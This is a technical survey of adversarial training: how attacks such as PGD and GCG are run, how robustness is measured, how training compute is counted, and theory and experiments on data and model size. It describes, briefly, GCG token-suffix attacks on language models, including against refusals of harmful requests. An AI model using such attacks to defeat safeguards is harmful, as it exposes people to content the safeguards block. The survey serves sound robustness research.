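# Sample and Compute Efficiency of Adversarial Training as Models Grow

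## What adversarial training is and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning models robust against inputs that someone has altered to fool them. During training, an attack algorithm searches for small changes to the training inputs that make the model err, and the model learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. The search takes a lot of computation because it runs the model many times for each input, and each run takes more computation on a larger model. But larger models may need fewer altered inputs to become robust. Whether robustness takes fewer resources as models grow therefore depends on whether one counts inputs, total computation, or computation as a share of what the model's original training took.

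### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised correctly, and moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still used the panda to introduce the subject.

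Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m, ignoring sign. An attacker who raises the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers the rest by ε increases the sum by ε × m × n. Each shift is tiny, but an image has many thousands of pixel values, so the total can be large.

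Attacks on text work differently because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.007. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models to separate spam from ordinary email. One test email, which is not spam, is an automatic notice that the hourly download of a schedule has failed. The attack leaves the notice unchanged and appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that begin "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The added text is meaningless to a human reader but is meant to push the classifier towards labelling the email as spam.

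The threat model is the stated set of limits on what an attacker may change. For images, the usual limit in this literature is a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). For the spam classifier, it is ten added tokens. The limits should also guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, because otherwise the model could be marked wrong for classifying the changed input correctly. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks to guarantee this and checked random samples from the others by hand.

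Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on such examples. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. Two networks trained instead on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images, so the benefit came from choosing the changes to increase the model's error. Choosing them also takes most of the computation in adversarial training.

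### The objective and the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single min-max objective, which later work has largely kept:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, and θ denotes the model's parameters, which training adjusts. The attacker's change to x is δ, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. It is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. E is the average over the data, and the outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce the average worst-case loss.

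In practice the two parts alternate. For each batch of images, the attack searches for δ while the parameters are frozen. An ordinary training step then updates the parameters, using x + δ in place of x. Because this update changes the model, the attack has to start again for the next batch.

The standard attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random allowed δ and repeats one update:

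new δ = P( δ + α × sign(g) )

The gradient g has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 or −1, discarding its size. The step size is α. The projection P moves any value outside the limits to the nearest allowed one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with ten such steps of 2/255 each, under the 8/255 limit. If a pixel's change starts at +3/255 and three steps in a row increase it, it would reach +9/255, so the projection returns it to +8/255. Some methods take only one step to reduce computation.

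PGD does not always find the worst allowed change, so the objective's guarantee holds only approximately. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is a conjecture, and it does not cover attacks that work without gradients.

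The counterpart for text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with an arbitrary string of added tokens. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those tokens and uses it to list promising single-token swaps. It then runs the model on a batch of candidate strings, each with one swap, and keeps the string that works best as an attack. Howe and colleagues considered the 256 most promising substitutes and tried 128 candidates per iteration.

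### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) defines the ideal version, which counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change. A real attack tries only some of these changes, so its result is an upper bound on the ideal figure, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

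Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this problem distorted much of the early literature. They traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant does not change its decisions, but it can shrink the cross-entropy gradient so far that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

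Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. They ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

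AutoAttack is slow, so researchers often use PGD for the many measurements in a scaling study. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for their scaling plots and noted that accuracies under this attack tend to be about 1% higher than under AutoAttack. That gap matters when two models' accuracies differ by only a point or two.

Studies of language models more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack but gets wrong afterwards. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 90 of those. The attack success rate is 90/900, or 10%, while robust accuracy is 810/1,000, or 81%. In general, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Howe and colleagues chose the success rate because it separates a lack of robustness from a lack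 of ability. For models that write free text, they had another language model judge the answers, and they counted only harmful requests that the attacked model had refused before the attack.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the forward pass, which computes the output from the input, at about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters. It puts the backward pass, which computes the gradients, at about twice as much, so the total is about 6N FLOPs per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the forward pass takes 2N because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.

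The backward pass computes two sets of gradients, each of which takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is used for the training update. The gradient with respect to the activations, the intermediate values inside the network, carries the error signal back from layer to layer. Together they take 4N floating-point operations per token. Adding 2N for the forward pass gives 6N per training token, or 6ND for D tokens.

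The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, typically less than 10% of the total for the models in the GPT-3 paper. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, still bases its estimates for language models on the factor of 6. Pythia is a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the same rule, pretraining, the general training that comes before any work on robustness, took about 1.8 × 10^12 × N FLOPs for a Pythia model with N parameters, or about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs for one with a billion.

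The constant is different for image classifiers, because a convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in the image. Debenedetti and colleagues list 10.5 billion FLOPs per forward pass for a network of 36 million parameters and 77.6 billion for one of 266 million, both about 146 times 2N. Compute per image still grows in proportion to N here, and the backward pass still takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

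An attack adds passes before the training update. Let F be the compute for one forward pass, so that an ordinary training step takes 3F. The simplest count, which follows the description in Debenedetti and colleagues, treats each attack step as one full forward and one full backward pass, or 3F. With K attack steps and the training update, the total is 3KF + 3F, which is K + 1 times the compute of an ordinary step, or 11 times for ten attack steps.

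Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at a factor of 9 for the same number of steps. An attack changes the image but not the parameters, so its backward pass can skip the parameter gradients, which halves the compute for that pass. Each attack step then takes 2F instead of 3F, where F is the compute for one forward pass. With an ordinary training update, ten-step training would take 20F + 3F = 23F, or about 7.7 times the normal amount.

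The rest of their figure comes from their loss function, TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. The attack needs one extra forward pass to compute the clean output. The training update takes 6F instead of 3F because it processes two versions of each image. The total is 27F, nine times the 3F of ordinary training.

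| Way of counting ten-step training | Attack | Training update | Total | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backward pass in every attack step | 30F | 3F | 33F | 11 |
| Gradients for the image only | 20F | 3F | 23F | 7.7 |
| Gradients for the image only, TRADES loss | 21F | 6F | 27F | 9 |

The figures 9 and 11 differ in both the accounting and the loss, and these differences partly cancel. Comparing compute figures from two studies therefore requires checking both. With full backward passes, the TRADES recipe would take 37F, more than 12 times the compute of ordinary training. None of these multiples depends on N, however. Ten attack steps increase training compute several-fold, by the same factor at every model size, so the choice of counting method shifts a compute curve up or down without changing its slope.

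GCG takes far more compute per iteration than PGD. In Howe and colleagues' setup, each iteration takes a forward pass, a backward pass for the token gradients, and 128 forward passes to try the candidates, or roughly 130F, where F is the compute for one forward pass. Each round of their training attacks 200 emails and then trains on 1,000. With eight GCG iterations per email, the search takes about 208,000F and the training takes 3,000F, a ratio of about 70 to 1. Storing the calculations for the unchanged part of the email can reduce the search compute considerably. Even so, an estimate that left out the search would miss most of the compute, so Howe and colleagues count both search and training.

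### What counts as a sample

In this literature, "sample" can refer to several quantities, which can differ widely within one experiment. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust model on 300 million unique synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The model reached its final robustness after about 500 million images seen, counting repeats. The number of unique images measures how much data someone had to collect or generate, while the number of images seen determines the compute, because the attack runs again each time an image is used.

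In the language-model experiments of Howe and colleagues, the number of attacked examples generated differs from the number of examples trained on. Each round adds 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trains the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data, with at most 800 from the pool. After five rounds, the attack has produced 1,000 examples and the model has trained on 5,000, of which 2,800 were attacked, many of them repeats from earlier rounds. Because every round is the same size, the models would rank in the same order whether plotted against rounds, attacked examples generated or training examples. The values on the axis would differ, though, and none of them is directly comparable with a count of unique images.

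### Three measures of efficiency

Efficiency can only be measured against a fixed target, such as an attack success rate of at most 10% under a stated attack. Sample efficiency is measured by how few training examples a model needs to reach the target, and compute efficiency by how few total FLOPs it needs, including those used to generate attacks. Relative compute is that FLOP total divided by the FLOPs used to pretrain the same model. It does not apply to classifiers trained adversarially from scratch, such as the CIFAR-10 models of Bartoldson and colleagues, because they have no separate pretraining.

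Which measure is most useful depends on the constraint. If attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them, the number of examples matters most. Total FLOPs matter most to a laboratory with fixed computing time, and relative compute matters most to a developer who plans to spend a set fraction of each model's training budget on robustness.

A short derivation links them. Suppose the number of examples needed to reach the target falls with model size as N^−a, for some positive number a. The cost of each example, attack included, rises in proportion to N. Total compute is the product of the two:

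N^−a × N = N^(1−a)

If every model in the family pretrained on the same amount of data, pretraining compute also rises in proportion to N. Dividing by it gives relative compute:

N^(1−a) / N = N^−a

When models have equal pretraining data, relative compute falls exactly as fast as the number of examples. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses this relationship for the Pythia models, which meet that condition.

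If a = 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 100^0.5 = 10 times fewer examples. Each example takes 100 times more compute, so the total compute for adversarial training rises tenfold. Pretraining also takes 100 times more compute, so adversarial training compute as a fraction of pretraining compute falls to one tenth of its previous value. The larger model is therefore more efficient in examples and relative compute, but less efficient in total compute. Total compute would fall with size only if a exceeded 1, meaning that a model 100 times larger would need less than a hundredth of the examples.

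Many model families do not satisfy the condition on pretraining data. If developers increase the data in proportion to N, pretraining compute grows as N^2 and relative compute falls as N^−(1+a). In the same example, relative compute would fall to one thousandth. Even if the larger model needed as many examples as the small one, it would fall to one hundredth, purely because pretraining compute would grow faster than adversarial training compute. In Qwen2.5, a newer family of language models, the smallest model probably had more pretraining data than the larger ones. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the smallest and 10.5 trillion for each of the others.

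The derivation also requires the same attack strength at every model size. If larger models train against attacks with more steps, the compute per example rises faster than N. Stronger attacks also produce more informative examples, which may partly explain why a larger model needs fewer of them. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, attack strength at a given round depended on model size. They raised the number of GCG iterations from 8 to 64 during training, but gave their smallest model 60 rounds and their largest only 5, to spend similar compute on each. By round 5, the largest model faced 64-iteration attacks, while the smallest faced attacks of about 13 iterations. Canale, who reanalysed the data, warns that the slower increase in attack strength plausibly inflates the compute needed to make small models robust, and so makes compute appear to grow more slowly with size than it would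 under one fixed recipe.

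## Two theorems on the data and parameters robustness needs

The compute formulas above start from the assumption that a larger model needs fewer training examples to become robust. Theory supports this assumption only indirectly. One theorem shows that robustness can take many more examples than ordinary accuracy, and another shows that it can take many more parameters, but neither shows that extra parameters reduce the number of examples needed.

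### Examples needed in a Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, which can represent pixel values, and belongs to class +1 or −1. The average input is an unknown vector μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. Each input is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector μ has length √d, so its typical coordinate has size 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

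In high dimensions, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, but the evidence adds up across coordinates. A simple classifier combines this evidence by averaging the training inputs, after flipping the sign of those from class −1, and using the result as its weights. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single training example is enough for this classifier to reach 99% ordinary accuracy with high probability. But small adversarial changes also add up across coordinates, so if an attacker can change every coordinate by up to a constant ε, 99% robust accuracy takes on the order of ε²√d examples.

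Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, σ is 5, and the weights are scaled to length 1. After n training examples, a new input from class +1 gets an average score of about 100/√(1 + 25/n), with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier is right if the score is positive. With one example the average is 19.6, almost four standard deviations above zero, so the error is below 0.1%.

If the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.5, the most harmful change lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 80. The average score then drops by 40, to about −20, and the classifier gets nearly every attacked input wrong. For 99% robust accuracy, the average score before the attack has to be about 52, which is 40 to offset the attack plus about 12 (2.33 standard deviations) to allow for the noise. Nine training examples give an average of 51.4 and ten give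 53.5, so the classifier needs ten.

The same calculation for higher dimensions, with σ kept at half of d^(1/4), gives these numbers:

| Dimension d | Noise σ | Examples for 99% ordinary accuracy | Examples for 99% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 1 | 60 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 510 |

The first hundredfold increase in dimension multiplies the requirement for robustness by 6, and the second multiplies it by 8.5. The factor approaches 10, the square root of 100, because the allowance for noise becomes small compared with the effect of the attack.

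Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. Robust error stays close to 50% if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. In the proof, μ is random, with standard Gaussian coordinates. The best estimate of μ after n examples has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times as big. When n is small, even the largest is below ε, so the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. Requiring the largest coordinate to be below ε gives the stated bound, since σ² is proportional to √d.

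This bound holds for a classifier of any size, but it depends on the data. In the same paper's second data model, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs only one example. A similar thresholding layer reduced the data needed on MNIST, a set of 60,000 nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

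On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. It classified 87% of clean test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones. They suggested that the dataset might be too small for robust training, and later studies addressed this by adding synthetic images.

### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02. They considered a model with N parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means that it has memorized some of the noise. With high probability, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for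 the closeness of the fit, such a model has

L ≥ √(nd/N)

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n examples, but with N = n the bound gives L ≥ √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters. For 60,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that is 6 million parameters instead of 60,000.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Without noise, even a small model class might include a smooth function that fits every label.
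- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large. Otherwise a single huge number could encode a whole catalogue of functions, and counting parameters would mean nothing.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within roughly L/√d of its average on most inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

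The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry keeps the output of any fixed function with Lipschitz constant L near a single value, so the function can't often output both +1 and −1. At least one of the two outputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common in the data, the function fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

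If a model class contains M functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most M × exp(−nd/L²). A class with N parameters behaves like a finite set of about exp(N) functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, because functions with nearly equal parameters are nearly the same. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless N is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above. The full proof replaces the exact fit with a correlation between the model's outputs and the label noise.

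Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit. Their construction stores the d coordinates and the label of every training example, n(d + 1) numbers in total, and places a smooth bump of the right height around each example. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the bumps do not overlap. The function fits the training data smoothly but does not generalize, because a new point from the same sphere almost certainly falls outside every bump, where the function outputs zero.

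Later work has tested the law's assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped isoperimetry and got a bound of order √(n/N) for models with limited weights. This bound lacks the factor d, so the claim that smoothness requires d times more parameters depends on how the data are distributed. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, kept the factor d under a weaker concentration condition when n is large enough relative to N, and also kept it for certain sequences of dependent examples. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They again found that a close fit with a large distance requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the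 distance grew with network width.

### Network size in the first experiments

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size in 2017, before either theorem appeared. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled its size and trained each version against attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider.

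When trained against PGD, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate on clean images. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked images fell. Bubeck and Sellke read from the published MNIST graph that robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, which is chance for ten digits, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

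Bubeck and Sellke compared these sizes with their own law. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With 60,000 images, nd is then between about 1 million and 10 million. This is closer to the observed sizes than the 60,000 parameters that a plain fit would suggest, but the range is tenfold because of the assumed dimension alone. The law also concerns training error and Euclidean distance, while the experiment measured test accuracy under per-pixel attacks. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative. Their similar estimate for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, was 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

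The MNIST experiment varied network size with the training set fixed. It shows that a network can be too small to become robust in this way, and that accuracy rises as networks grow beyond that size. It does not measure how many images a network with 3 million parameters would need to match one with 200,000.

### Whether larger models need fewer examples

The two theorems show that robustness takes a lot of data and a lot of parameters, but they don't imply that larger models need less data. In the Gaussian model, the averaging classifier has only d parameters and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible sample count, so a larger model could reduce that count by at most a logarithmic factor. The law of robustness gives a minimum size for a smooth fit to n examples, but it does not guarantee that training a larger model will find such a fit, or that the fit will carry over to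 new inputs.

A simple formula shows what is missing. Suppose the robust test error of a model with N parameters trained on n examples is

A(N) + B(N) × n^−b

where A(N) is the error that remains with unlimited data, B(N) sets how much error a shortage of data adds, and b is positive. The number of examples needed for a target error E is then

n = ( B(N) / (E − A(N)) )^(1/b)

Let b be 0.5 and the target 40%. If a small model has a floor A of 30% and a large one has a floor of 20%, the gap between floor and target doubles from 10 to 20 points, so the large model needs a quarter as many examples. This holds only if B is the same for both. If the large model's B is twice the small model's, both need the same number of examples.

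The further assumption is that A falls with model size and B does not rise enough to cancel the gain. The law of robustness gives some reason to expect A to fall, since a model that is too small cannot fit the data smoothly, but it places no limit on B.

Prior knowledge is one way model size could matter. Schmidt and colleagues noted that their lower bound might not apply to an algorithm with prior information about μ. Pretraining might supply such information, and larger models might acquire more of it, but this is a hypothesis and does not follow from the theorem.

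Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analyzed a case in which size does help. They studied simplified transformers that learn a task from k examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters, while an adversary shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. Their upper bound on the worst-case error adds two main terms to the ordinary error, one proportional to ρ√(d/m) and the other to ρ²/√k, where m is the width of each attention head. A larger m shrinks the first term, so the second can be larger and fewer examples can meet the same error limit. In tests on synthetic data with m from 4 to 1,024, the largest tolerable shift grew as m^0.453, close to the predicted m^0.5.

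The result depends on sensitivity to the shift falling as √(d/m). But the sensitivity bound in the lemma cited for this rate does not contain m, so the benefit of size is closer to an assumption than a conclusion. The setting also involves no adversarial training.

The effect of model size on robustness also depends on the architecture. Peter reports a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust at any number of parameters. Another type of model in the same analysis became robust at about nd parameters.

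*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addressed the link between smooth fitting and robustness on new inputs, which Bubeck and Sellke had left open. If a model's average squared error on clean training data is R, its robust training error under changes of size ρ is at most (√R + Lρ)². Its robust test error is at least the variance of the label noise. If that variance is 0.25, R is 0.04 and Lρ is 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.09, while the robust test error is at least 0.25. Making the model smoother reduces the upper bound on training error but not the lower bound on test error, so a smooth fit to noisy data can look robust in training and fail on new inputs.

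Two results from 2026 bound the number of examples robust learning needs in the worst case over all data distributions. Both use the VC dimension V of a model class, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that the number of examples needed grows only linearly with V when some model in the class is perfectly robust; the best earlier bound was exponential. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) extended this to classes with no perfectly robust model and showed that, up to constant factors, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case.

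This is compatible with the Gaussian result. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the worst-case bound already allows on the order of d examples, more than the √d that robustness takes in the Gaussian model. Robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning in that model because ordinary learning is unusually easy for its distribution. The new bound doesn't favour large models, because it rises with V, which usually rises with the number of parameters. The number of examples needed also depends on whether the classifier must be robust to every allowed change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which robustness to all but a small fraction of the changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

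Both 2026 proofs rely on bagging, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines their votes. A single robustly trained model can fail even with unlimited data. Montasser proved that, for some classes, any method that learns only by running robust training must run it at least 2^(V+1) − 1 times, or 2,047 times when V is 10, no matter how many examples are available. In those cases, learning from fewer examples requires much more computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that combining many models may be a form of overparameterization, comparable to enlarging a single model, but they have not proved the two equivalent.

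## Fast adversarial training with one attack step

Training with ten-step PGD takes roughly 8 to 11 times as much compute as ordinary training, and most of the extra compute goes into the attack. The simplest way to reduce it is to take one step instead of ten. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. Later researchers found that networks trained with FGSM resisted FGSM attacks but not PGD attacks, and most of them abandoned one-step training until 2019.

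### Free adversarial training

An ordinary training update already includes a backward pass, and with little extra work that pass can also give the gradient for the image. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this to build the attack at almost no additional cost. Their "free" adversarial training repeats three steps m times on the same batch:

1. Run the network on x + δ and compute the loss.
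2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for both the parameters and the image.
3. Update the parameters, and move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the image gradient, clipping it to the limit.

Each batch starts from the final δ of the previous batch. The method divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the number of updates the same as in ordinary training. A run of 80 nominal epochs with m = 8 therefore goes through the data ten times, using each batch eight times in a row.

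On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network took 780 minutes to train normally, 785 minutes with free training at m = 8, and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD. Free training reached 46.3% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, slightly above the 45.5% of the PGD-trained network. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, free training brought a ResNet-50 to 43% robust accuracy in under 50 hours on four GPUs. At 4/255, free training reached 31.8%, while two-step PGD reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Free training is still used as a substitute for PGD that needs less compute, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

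### Fast adversarial training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a non-zero δ. They went back to plain FGSM and added a random start:

δ = P( η + α × sign(g) )

Here η is random noise between −ε and +ε for each pixel value, g is the gradient at x + η, and P clips the result to the limit. The step size α is 1.25ε, or 10/255 when ε is 8/255. A pixel whose perturbation starts at −3/255 and moves up ends at +7/255, which is within the limit.

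Fast training needs a separate backward pass for the attack, so each update takes more compute than in free training. With F again the compute for one forward pass, the counts per parameter update are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Compute, full backward passes | Compute, image gradients only in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 3F | 3F |
| Free | 1 | 1 | 3F | 3F |
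| Fast | 2 | 2 | 6F | 5F |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 11 | 33F | 23F |

By either count, fast training takes about a fifth as much compute per update as ten-step PGD. Wong and colleagues measured epoch times of 13 seconds for free training, 25 for fast training and 105 for seven-step PGD. The ratio of these times, 1 to 1.9 to 8, is close to the 1 to 2 to 8 expected from the count with full backward passes.

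Fast training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of that difference came from other changes Wong and colleagues made: a different network, half-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD and free training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the one-step attack itself cut training time by a factor of 2.8. The comparison also depends on the target accuracy, since in longer runs seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while fast training reached 46.1% in 12.

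On ImageNet, fast training matched free training's 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 12 hours instead of 52, again partly because it used lower precision and started with smaller images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with one attack step can suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step attacks, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. They found that it happened when FGSM training had no random start, and when fast training used a step of 16/255 instead of 10/255. In both cases the network had been fairly robust earlier in training but ended with 0% accuracy under PGD.

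Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network would have seemed suddenly much more robust if it had been tested only against FGSM, the attack used in training.

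Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 25 to 100 batches to see what happens within that epoch. The main fall took 75 batches. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the one-step and PGD attacks had started to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier, but measurements taken once per epoch miss this brief warning.

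The cause is the shape of the loss around each image. If the loss is linear within the allowed region, its gradient is the same everywhere, so moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign gives exactly the worst allowed change. But when the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point is a poor predictor of the loss at the region's edge.

Suppose that an attack can move an image a distance t between 0 and 8 along one direction, and that the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × t × (8 − t). The slope at t = 0 is positive, so a one-step attack jumps to t = 8. There the loss is 0.2, the same as on the clean image, and the network still gives the correct label a probability of 82%. PGD with steps of 2 stops at t = 4, where the loss is 1.8 and that probability is 17%. One-step training never uses the points in between, so it doesn't correct the error there. Wong and colleagues saw this pattern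 in collapsed networks, where more of the successful changes PGD found were between the clean value and the limit rather than at the limit.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the limit. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the collapse occurred.

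Pan's measurements help explain why training does not recover. He moved in a straight line from a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust throughout, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. Such a small difference in loss does almost nothing to push gradient descent back toward the robust weights. It is also hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy, which should have lowered the training loss noticeably. Pan's heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even for confident correct answers, may explain some of the discrepancy.

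### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the attacked images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to the extreme values of −ε or +ε, which removes most of the variety. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with normal PGD (50.6% against 50.5%).

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Some pixels start with a change in the opposite direction to the attack step, so they end short of the limit. With α = 1.25ε and ε = 8/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. In each case, they stopped training before any collapse.

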